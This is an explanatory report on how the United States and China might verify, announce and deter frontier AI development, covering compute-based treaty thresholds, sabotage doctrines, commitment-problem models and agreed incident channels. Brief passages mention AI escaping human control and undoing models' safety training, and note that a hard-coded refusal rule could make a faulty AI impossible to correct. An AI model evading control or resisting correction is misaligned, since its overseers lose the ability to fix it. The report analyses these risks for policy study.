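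A rival also has to trust the hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden functions. They think devices outside the chip, such as monitors on network cables, are more promising because the two sides could build them together using older, simpler technology.

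### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that meters cannot measure, such as a project's purpose. If a secret programme needs 100 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so that year. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government would choose staff for their loyalty and could threaten their families. Baker and colleagues therefore rate whistleblower programmes as simple to set up but of uncertain effectiveness, and rate interviews similarly.

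### How soon could this work?

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Feasible now if the main producers cooperate | Does not find chips already sold |
| Satellites and electricity records | Available now | Small or disguised sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Quick to set up | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Nobody has tested them at scale |
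| New security features on the chip | 2 to 5 years to develop, then 1 to 2 to retrofit or about 4 to replace existing chips | Hidden functions and determined hackers |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because armed forces will not let rivals study these weapons closely. In April 2026, Harack argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing secrets.

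These lead times count from the start of a serious effort, and progress has been slow. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in secure chips in the year or more before November 2025. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for teams to try to defeat proposed checks, and a year later Baker and colleagues still listed this as work to be done. For now, a rival can often confirm that a large declared data centre exists and roughly how much computing it can do, but cannot reliably confirm the size or purpose of the training run inside.

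### A draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty under which a coalition of states led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is useful here because it sets specific deadlines and numbers for declarations.

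| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The operator reports the run before it starts, with all code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would have covered existing models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three other proposals, one with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP and two with 10²⁷. All four use the amount of computing as a stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that it would be better to approve each project on evidence that it is safe, but that AI safety is not yet understood well enough to do this.

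The draft also requires a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to list each cluster's location, its chips and how they are connected, and would have to update the list at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since an appendix allows two years to find all clusters of 16 to 100 H100s.

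Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch a possible sequence:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and share limited information about chips and research.
2. They open secure channels, give notice of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including what these can do and where they run.
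3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They put the full agreement into force.

The second stage is meant to stop either side from mistaking rapid progress for preparations to attack. It comes before verified limits, so a government would still have to judge most notices by the sender's incentives and what its own intelligence agencies could find.

The draft's rules for inspecting suspected secret sites have a serious weakness. Any member can request an inspection, but a council must approve it by consensus, and at first the council consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. Both would continue their own intelligence operations, which might reveal a secret site but would not give inspectors access to it.

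If checks fail, the draft treaty allows members to sabotage or bomb a forbidden project as a last resort. The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Members agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression if it meets the treaty's requirements. The statement is due when the attack begins or "as soon as security permits", so it may not give anyone time to leave.

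### How much warning does a declaration buy?

If a state declares a cluster but then starts a forbidden run, its rivals have until the run reaches the threshold to respond. That time is the threshold divided by the number of operations the cluster performs each second. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 manages about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic. A cluster of 10,000 performs 10¹⁹, so it reaches 10²⁴ in 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours. The same calculation gives:

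| Cluster, in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | over 300 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | about 2,000 years |

Large clusters would need somewhat longer in practice, because chips lose time waiting for one another.

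The draft's procedures are too slow for the clusters that matter most. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the council approves an inspection, the host has another 24 hours to open the site. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s could cross the limit before the acknowledgment was due. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 12 days, which would leave time for both the explanation and the inspection if the complaint came early enough.

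A higher limit on training compute gives more warning before a training run exceeds it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which is long enough for diplomats to meet and inspectors to travel. But a higher limit also permits much more powerful models, and the draft sets its limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

If the ceiling on training compute is low, most of the warning has to come before training starts. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips would take less time than the 14 days' notice for moving chips. Inspectors at a declared site could stop a forbidden run within minutes if they recognised it. A hidden cluster gives no such warning, so rivals may learn of the run only when it is over.

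### More efficient algorithms

Fixed computing thresholds become less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. That is too little to require a report under the draft, and sixteen H100s could complete the training in three days.

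The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would then need to find clusters too small for satellites to recognise. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have reduced the computing required by a factor of seven on its own. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training. Enforcement would rely on interviews, embedded auditors and checks on where researchers work. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be hard to detect.

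### Spreading out the training

A state could also divide 10,000 H100s into 625 groups of 16, each small enough that it would not have to be registered on its own. Connecting them to train one model would break the rules, but no single site would look suspicious from outside. Slow connections between sites make such training difficult, and the draft forbids research that would make it easier. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which training across many sites works almost as well as training at one, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

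### Changing a model after the inspection

An evaluation describes only the version of a model that the evaluators tested, even if they were outsiders working inside the company. The owner can train the model further the next day. The draft doesn't require a report for extra training below 10²² FLOP, an amount that 16 H100s can do in a week. New instructions or tools can also change what a model does without any training.

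A cryptographic commitment would help inspectors detect changes made to a model after testing. If the string computed from the model in use doesn't match the one computed from the tested model, inspectors know that someone has changed it. They still don't know whether the change was a harmless repair, and they learn nothing about copies running elsewhere. A declaration of test results is therefore believable only if inspectors repeat their checks for as long as the model is in use.

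### Intrusiveness

States resist the checks that would reassure a rival most because those checks would also be the most useful to a spy or saboteur. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give an international body supervised access to all the code and data behind each reported run. It would also require governments to keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers, but answer that uncontrolled superintelligence could concentrate power far more, an argument that will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is likely.

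As a compromise, the draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably insist on this, but these sites are where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

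## Can announcements prevent an attack on a leading AI project?

A rival might still attack a leading AI project even if inspectors could confirm everything the project declared. Good inspections would show the rival how far behind it was and how soon the gap would become dangerous.

### War without secrets

The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this motive in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite as a classic account of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. A rising country would like to promise its rival a fair share in future, but both sides know that it will gain by breaking the promise once it is stronger.

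In a simple example of the argument, two countries divide something worth 100 a year for two years. The declining country would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. A war settles the division for the remaining time, and each side loses 10 by fighting.

- Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining country.
- Waiting is worth at most 110. The rising country can hand over the whole 100 this year, but next year it will offer only 10, because that is all its rival could then expect from a war (0.2 × 100 − 10).

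The declining country therefore attacks, although both countries would prefer a deal that gave it 100 this year and 40 next year. The rising country would keep 60 under that deal and can expect only 50 from war, but nobody can make it hand over the 40 next year.

Advance notice helps if the rival overestimates how much the balance of power will shift. The rival has no reason to attack now if it will still have at least a 40% chance of winning a war next year, so proof that its chance will be 50%, rather than the 20% it feared, would prevent the war. If its fear is accurate, notice changes neither its chance of winning next year nor the 40% threshold.

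The declining country could instead threaten to stop its rival's growth, hoping the rival will choose not to grow. A rising country that visibly gave up its growth could offer 70 this year and 60 next year, just enough to prevent war, and keep 70 for itself, which is more than the 50 it expects from fighting. Alternatively, the rising country could look for a way to limit what it can do later. Both ideas have supporters among people who write about AI.

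### Publishing the threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.) They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

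1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers damage it secretly, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable power supplies or the cooling of the chips.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this escalation ladder public. If everyone knows that a state is ready to sabotage dangerous projects, and how severe each measure is meant to be, the victim of a cyberattack is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. A government that expects sabotage also has less reason to begin a project it won't be able to finish. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which supports MAIM, argues that the United States must make clear its attitude to rivals' destabilising projects.

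The strategy also calls for data centres to be open to view, so that a saboteur can tell whether servers are part of a bid for dominance or are answering customers' questions. Visibility helps the threatened country too, because giving up a project protects it only if rivals can see that it has done so. The strategy recommends building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

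Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) separates this argument's prediction that states will sabotage one another's projects, whether or not anyone advises it, from its recommendation to make such a standoff more likely and more stable. Publishing threats is much easier to defend if the prediction is right. If states would otherwise leave each other's projects alone, the threats would create the danger they are supposed to manage.

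### Could the threatener see what it wants to stop?

Jason Ross Arnold thinks intelligence agencies can't monitor AI projects as well as MAIM requires. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch but may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

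Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that at least a dozen American laboratories were already building frontier models, some at several sites. A country that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced than they are. Monitoring a project through spies also looks much like trying to steal from it.

Misjudging a rival's AI project in either direction could be disastrous. If analysts miss a real breakthrough, the rival may become dominant. If China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for an attempt to build superintelligence, it may sabotage a harmless project and start a war.

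False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one large project in 20 is a genuine bid for dominance, and analysts flag 90% of genuine bids but also 10% of harmless projects. Out of 200 projects, they would flag 9 of the 10 genuine bids and 19 of the 190 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that without an agreed framework, frightened states would attack even earlier. They expect transparency and verification to reduce errors. They also say most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

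The reply is partly right, because states can fear a rival's AI whether or not anyone has published a doctrine. But it doesn't show that a public threat helps while states have poor visibility into rival projects. A government that has promised to sabotage bids for dominance loses credibility each time it holds back, which gives it a new reason to act on weak evidence it could otherwise ignore. Most of the inspections that would improve the evidence are still years from being ready.

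### Where is the red line?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, object that MAIM has no obvious threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threshold is an intelligence recursion, meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development". They chose it because AI systems that design their own successors could give one state an overwhelming lead or escape human control.

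A recursion may be difficult to recognise from outside. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already be visible, because AI engineering now depends so much on AI coding agents. A laboratory can hand over its research one task at a time, and satellites will not detect when people stop making the important decisions. Delaney describes how a government could exploit this by increasing its computing power and the size of its training runs so gradually that no single step provokes an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, in which case rivals would learn of it too late.

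Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still restrain people. Governments can clarify vague threats by talking to each other, and if talk fails, the first acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has gone too far.

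The power grid is a weak precedent, partly because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. A national blackout would also be obvious to both sides, and a state that wanted to avoid retaliation would know what not to do. With AI research, the two sides could disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line. Using sabotage to communicate the line is also risky when the victim thinks it has done nothing unusual. The victim would have to work out from a damaged training run what its attacker objected to, as the North Vietnamese were supposed to work out what the bombing of part of Hanoi meant.

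### Would sabotage stay limited?

The RAND critics doubted that either country could carry out the more severe threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their argument that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If both relied on such threats anyway, each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

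Hendrycks and Khoja think much less force would be enough. Leading projects depend on huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and powerful states could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. They also object to RAND's description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. They expect international norms to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do.

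Unless norms change, an announcement won't settle who the aggressor is. China could call an American project a bid for dominance while the United States called it medical research, and each could sincerely describe its own next move as defensive. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack on it might seem more serious than the attacker intended.

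Secrecy complicates the lower steps of the ladder. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, argues that MAIM compares poorly with nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because its purpose is to disable a project rather than to punish one. An anonymous attack may be enough to stop a project, but it isn't enough to prevent escalation. A victim that can't identify the saboteur can't tell whether the saboteur is keeping to the published ladder, and it may blame the wrong country. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a government that doesn't know its systems are compromised may enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

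### Does the threat deter?

Another RAND objection is that a country threatened with sabotage has little to lose by defying the threat. Sabotage may destroy its project, but halting would end the project anyway, so it might as well carry on and hope to succeed. This holds only if the attacker would stop after destroying the project. If carrying on could lead to missile strikes or a wider war, the country clearly loses less by halting. Announcing a more limited attack therefore deters less.

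Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states would give way in practice, but they argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that didn't. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research. And if it protected its data centres while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have ample evidence that it was belligerent.

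Treating stronger defences around data centres as evidence of aggressive intent is dangerous, because the threat of attack gives peaceful governments as much reason as aggressive ones to build them. Refusing to negotiate would be better evidence, but some peaceful governments also refuse to negotiate under threat.

The target also has to believe the threat. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so Washington might assume that another was a bluff. A gradual series of attacks could correct this mistake, but would cause the damage the warning was meant to avoid.

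### Protecting the projects instead

Mueller has since developed a different approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks. Their aim is for the country to survive the transition whatever course it takes, not to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Their approach conflicts with MAIM, which needs projects to remain vulnerable.

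Mazarr proposes that the United States and China reassure each other by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects and by sharing some information about their policies. For resilience, they would also hide, disperse and defend their data centres. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He argues that peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM makes striking first a routine policy. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to solve the problem alone, and sees them as a basis for further measures.

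| Strategy | What the worried country announces | What the leading country announces | Treatment of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Which projects it will sabotage, and how | What its projects are doing | Visible and vulnerable |
| Mazarr's proposal | That it will not attack AI projects | The same, with assurances about its policy | Dispersed and defended |
| Restraint, as Patell and Guest propose it | Nothing in particular | That it will not use AI to threaten other countries' survival | Depends on the guarantees chosen |

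Hendrycks and Khoja warned in 2025 that an opaque and heavily defended race would cause panic. They have a point about timing, because protecting data centres takes years and a rival that watches the work may decide to attack before it is finished. But resilience can also help the country that is behind. If it can withstand whatever the leader's AI produces, it will be less vulnerable next year than it feared. In the two-country example, that would raise its chance of winning next year from 20% towards the 40% at which it could reasonably wait.

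### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the leading country could make a promise of good behaviour believable. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and restraint as deciding not to do this even when AI has made it easy. They write about the United States because they think it may gain such an advantage first.

Such a promise has to remain credible despite the "power shift problem". Good behaviour now is little evidence of good behaviour after gaining dominance, and a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied.

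Their appendix models the problem. The leading country is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It makes an offer, and then its rival decides whether to attack. If there is no attack, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. The appendix leaves the payoffs as letters, but illustrative numbers make the results easier to see:

- A preventive war costs each side 20.
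- Being trampled costs the rival 100.
- Trampling gains an aggressive leader 60 and a restrained leader nothing.
- The rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is aggressive.

Without an offer, the rival expects to lose 0.4 × 100 = 40 by waiting and 20 by fighting, so it attacks. The leader might then offer one of the following to prevent the war:

| Offer | Would a restrained leader accept the cost? | Would an aggressive leader? | Would the aggressive leader then trample? | Can the rival safely wait? |
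|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 10, whatever happens later | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a net gain of 50 | No |
| Spend 30, whatever happens later | No | Yes | Yes, for a net gain of 30 | No |
| Pay a penalty of 30 if it tramples | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a net gain of 30 | No |
| Pay a penalty of 70 if it tramples | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deposit 70, which it recovers if it behaves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

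A leader cannot show that it is restrained by spending money it loses however it later behaves (a sunk cost). A restrained leader will pay up to 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive leader will pay up to 80, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 60 by trampling. Any sum too high for the aggressive leader is therefore also too high for the restrained one. Because the aggressive leader gains more from being trusted, an expensive gesture of friendship could even be a sign that a leader is aggressive.

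A penalty for breaking the promise works if it is at least as large as the gain from trampling. Both kinds of leader then make the promise and keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces. Tying hands could therefore prevent a war in principle, though Patell and Guest doubt that voters or foreign governments would impose so large a penalty on a dominant country. If AI raised the gain from 60 to 600, a penalty of 70 would no longer be enough.

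The promise does reveal the leader's type if an aggressive leader is so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it can't use. Suppose the penalty for trampling is 90, and such a leader would lose 25 by promising and keeping its word, because its advantage would go unused. It would lose 30 by promising and then trampling, but only 20 by fighting immediately. It would therefore refuse to promise, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

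The leader's aims may also change after it makes a promise. Patell and Guest find that the rival will wait only if the chance of such a change is at most its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled, which here is 20 / 100 = 20%. If each election had a 10% chance of bringing aggressive people to power, the risk would be 19% after two elections and 27% after three. This assumes that the new government would trample the rival despite the penalty. A large enough penalty would restrain that government too, which is another reason to change a leader's incentives rather than demonstrate its good character.

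Patell and Guest suggest modest steps the United States could take soon. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand earlier notice of covert operations, which presidents can now delay or limit to eight congressional leaders. It could also get fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI. But announcing new rules for such weapons may suggest that the weapons are coming. Patell and Guest think this risk is probably worth taking, because a change in the rules is weak evidence that anyone is about to gain a decisive advantage.

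### What escrow would need

With escrow, whoever holds the leader's deposit, rather than angry voters, imposes the penalty. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow and offer a partial answer to each.

A deposit with a fixed return date restrains an aggressor only until that date. The United States could instead keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so the deposit would never need to be returned. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the custodian could return the deposit a set time after American AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

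The size of the deposit is also hard to set, since a fortune today may be worth little in an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. Chips have an advantage because they are likely to be most valuable when AI is most powerful, provided the owner keeps replacing the old ones.

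Finally, a country strong enough to overpower its rival may be strong enough to take its deposit back by force. The custodian could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, which would force the aggressor to strike two places at once. But the custodian would need reliable warning, because a false alarm would lead it to destroy an innocent country's property.

### Taking the option away

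A foreclosure guarantee, as Patell and Guest call it, would make trampling impossible or extremely difficult. A developer might remove dangerous abilities from its models, such as the ability to design new weapons, or train the models to refuse such work even when the developer's own government asked for it. But nobody yet knows how to make refusals reliable. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also undo its safety training cheaply, so a rival would have to rule out later changes as well as secret models.

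Even a perfectly obedient civilian model could help scientists invent something that an army later uses, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider having each model refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same restriction. Delaney's similar idea is that American models would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create models without this rule. A mechanism this hard to remove might make it impossible to correct a faulty AI, and it could preserve bad principles as easily as good ones. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

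Weapons could also have built-in restrictions. An "active shield" is a weapon that works only after the other side attacks. To reassure anyone, such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal and be hard to trigger or disable by deception. During negotiations, each side would push for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler restriction would disable a missile that entered a particular country's airspace. The missile would need to detect only its location, not who started the war.

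Patell and Guest also describe automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to a country's own military data centres if it strikes first. They compare this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint by one participant would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A dominant country would find it harder to talk its way out of an automatic penalty, but an enemy could fake evidence of a first strike to cut power to an innocent country's military data centres.

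Rendall and colleagues admit that no government is likely to accept such arrangements today, but they mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. That help would arrive with the technology that rivals fear, perhaps too late to reassure them.

### How much reassurance is enough?

A promise doesn't have to be perfect if the rival is unsure whether it is in danger. Patell and Guest stress that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to dominate anyone.

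Take a rival with the same costs as before, which attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible. If one is possible, it sees a 60% chance that the United States will get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%

The rival attacks, but if restraint measures lowered the last figure from 80% to 60%, the total would fall to 18% and the rival would wait. A rival certain of American dominance would be much harder to reassure, since the same measures would have to lower that figure from 80% to 20%. The promise may need to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

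But partial reassurance is fragile. If an impressive new model raised the rival's estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 50% to 70%, the total would rise from 18% to 25%, and the rival would attack even though the promise was as good as before. A government that relies on partial reassurance therefore has to strengthen its promises as its AI improves. Patell and Guest recommend continuous diplomacy partly because it can show whether the other side still believes the promises.

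### How likely is an attack?

Many analysts doubt that anyone will obtain a decisive strategic advantage. To have one over a nuclear power, a country would need to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it could tolerate. Delaney notes that countries can cut off their nuclear command systems from outside networks. Even if swarms of tiny drones blocked missile launchers, he thinks dozens of warheads would probably remain usable. A country that could defeat its rivals might still decide that a confrontation isn't worth it, because it would take resources away from economic growth and could put the country's own cities at risk.

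Wildeford and Delaney observed that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give anyone total power. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including Fearon, who add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

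*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether AI will transform the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities more widely available. A gradual change could still be alarming. A paper on OpenAI's website describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace in a technology that could help find missile submarines.

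A government's decision to attack depends more on what it believes about AI than on the technology itself. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden, decisive shift, and that most reports said Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will come to believe it would be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and he notes that China's willingness to attack would depend partly on how it expected the United States to respond.

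The formula from Patell and Guest's appendix helps explain why people who doubt there would be a war can still worry about sabotage. A rival attacks when the chance of being trampled exceeds the harm it would suffer from attacking divided by the harm of being trampled. Suppose the harm of being trampled is 100. If attacking means risking nuclear war, the harm from attacking might be 90 rather than 20, and the rival would wait unless it was more than 90% sure of being trampled. For a secret cyberattack that reliably stopped the project, the harm might be only 5, and the rival would attack if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 5%. A promise of restraint that is good enough to prevent a missile strike may therefore fail to stop hackers from damaging a training run.

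## What notice over AI have states proposed and agreed?

Most proposals for notice about AI have tried to keep an accident, or a machine's odd behaviour, from being mistaken for an attack, which is a smaller aim than preventing an attack on a leading project. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December neither had said publicly what counts as an incident.

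### Proposals from 2021 onwards

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed many measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), including an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft and weapons, which operate without a person steering them. It would be modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. When a crewed ship swerves towards another, the other captain can radio and ask why, but a drone boat has nobody aboard to answer, and its owner may not know why it turned. Agreed rules of behaviour would make it easier to tell a malfunction from a provocation. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous craft, keeping them out of certain tense areas, and keeping nuclear launch decisions under strict human control.

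A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, focused on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots rather than on drones. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels showing where content came from, joint exercises, and shared data and tests.

| Proposal | Misreading it aims to prevent | Position in December 2026 |
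|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters between autonomous craft (2021) | Taking a drone's malfunction for a deliberate provocation | Absent from the published US-China statements |
| Human control of nuclear launch (2021) | Fearing that a rival's machines could start a nuclear war | The US and China affirmed it in 2024 |
| Crisis hotline (2023) | Taking an AI accident for a deliberate act | The US and China agreed to set one up |
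| Incident sharing (2023) | Taking a fault common to many models for one country's weapon | A possible subject for the new US-China dialogue |
| Shared tests and joint exercises (2023) | Misjudging what a rival's models can do | The US expected to exchange testing methods with China |
| Descriptions of models and labels on content (2023) | Mistaking a forgery for a real statement, or a limited model for a powerful one | Mainly a matter for companies |

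*AI and International Security* (2023), by Ioana Puscas of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates failures of the technology from effects on relations between states, such as miscalculation and escalation. Notice mostly helps with the second kind of risk, since a message can explain a malfunction but can't repair it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that asked governments for their views but did not require them to give notice.

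Miotto has proposed adapting the Vienna Document to military AI, so that neighbours don't mistake an exercise or a new deployment for preparation to attack. The document's thresholds, such as 9,000 troops, would be hard to carry over because they have no obvious equivalent in software. Its procedure for asking about unusual activity looks more useful, since a government could demand an explanation without first agreeing on how to count AI systems. But members last agreed on a new version of the document in 2011, and Russia ignored the unusual-activity procedure before it invaded Ukraine.

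### How Washington and Beijing came to agree

The idea of an emergency line for AI between the United States and China dates from a 2023 summit in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

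In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed to limit AI's role in nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Centrum.cz's Czech-language report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes a narrower promise, that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain with humans. The narrower promise leaves a large gap, because a president could make the final decision while relying on an AI warning system that has mistaken a research rocket for an attack.

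Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. The administration became interested in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, an official said the United States and China should open a channel for AI, though its form was still undecided. Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue after the visit, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments feared misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs.

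The United States and China may not have agreed on much. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the summit and found that both used the word "stability", but Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

China and the US held the first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, which China's commerce ministry placed under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gave AI a regular meeting and two senior sponsors, but it also assigned accidents in computer networks to tariff negotiators.

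### Two versions of one agreement

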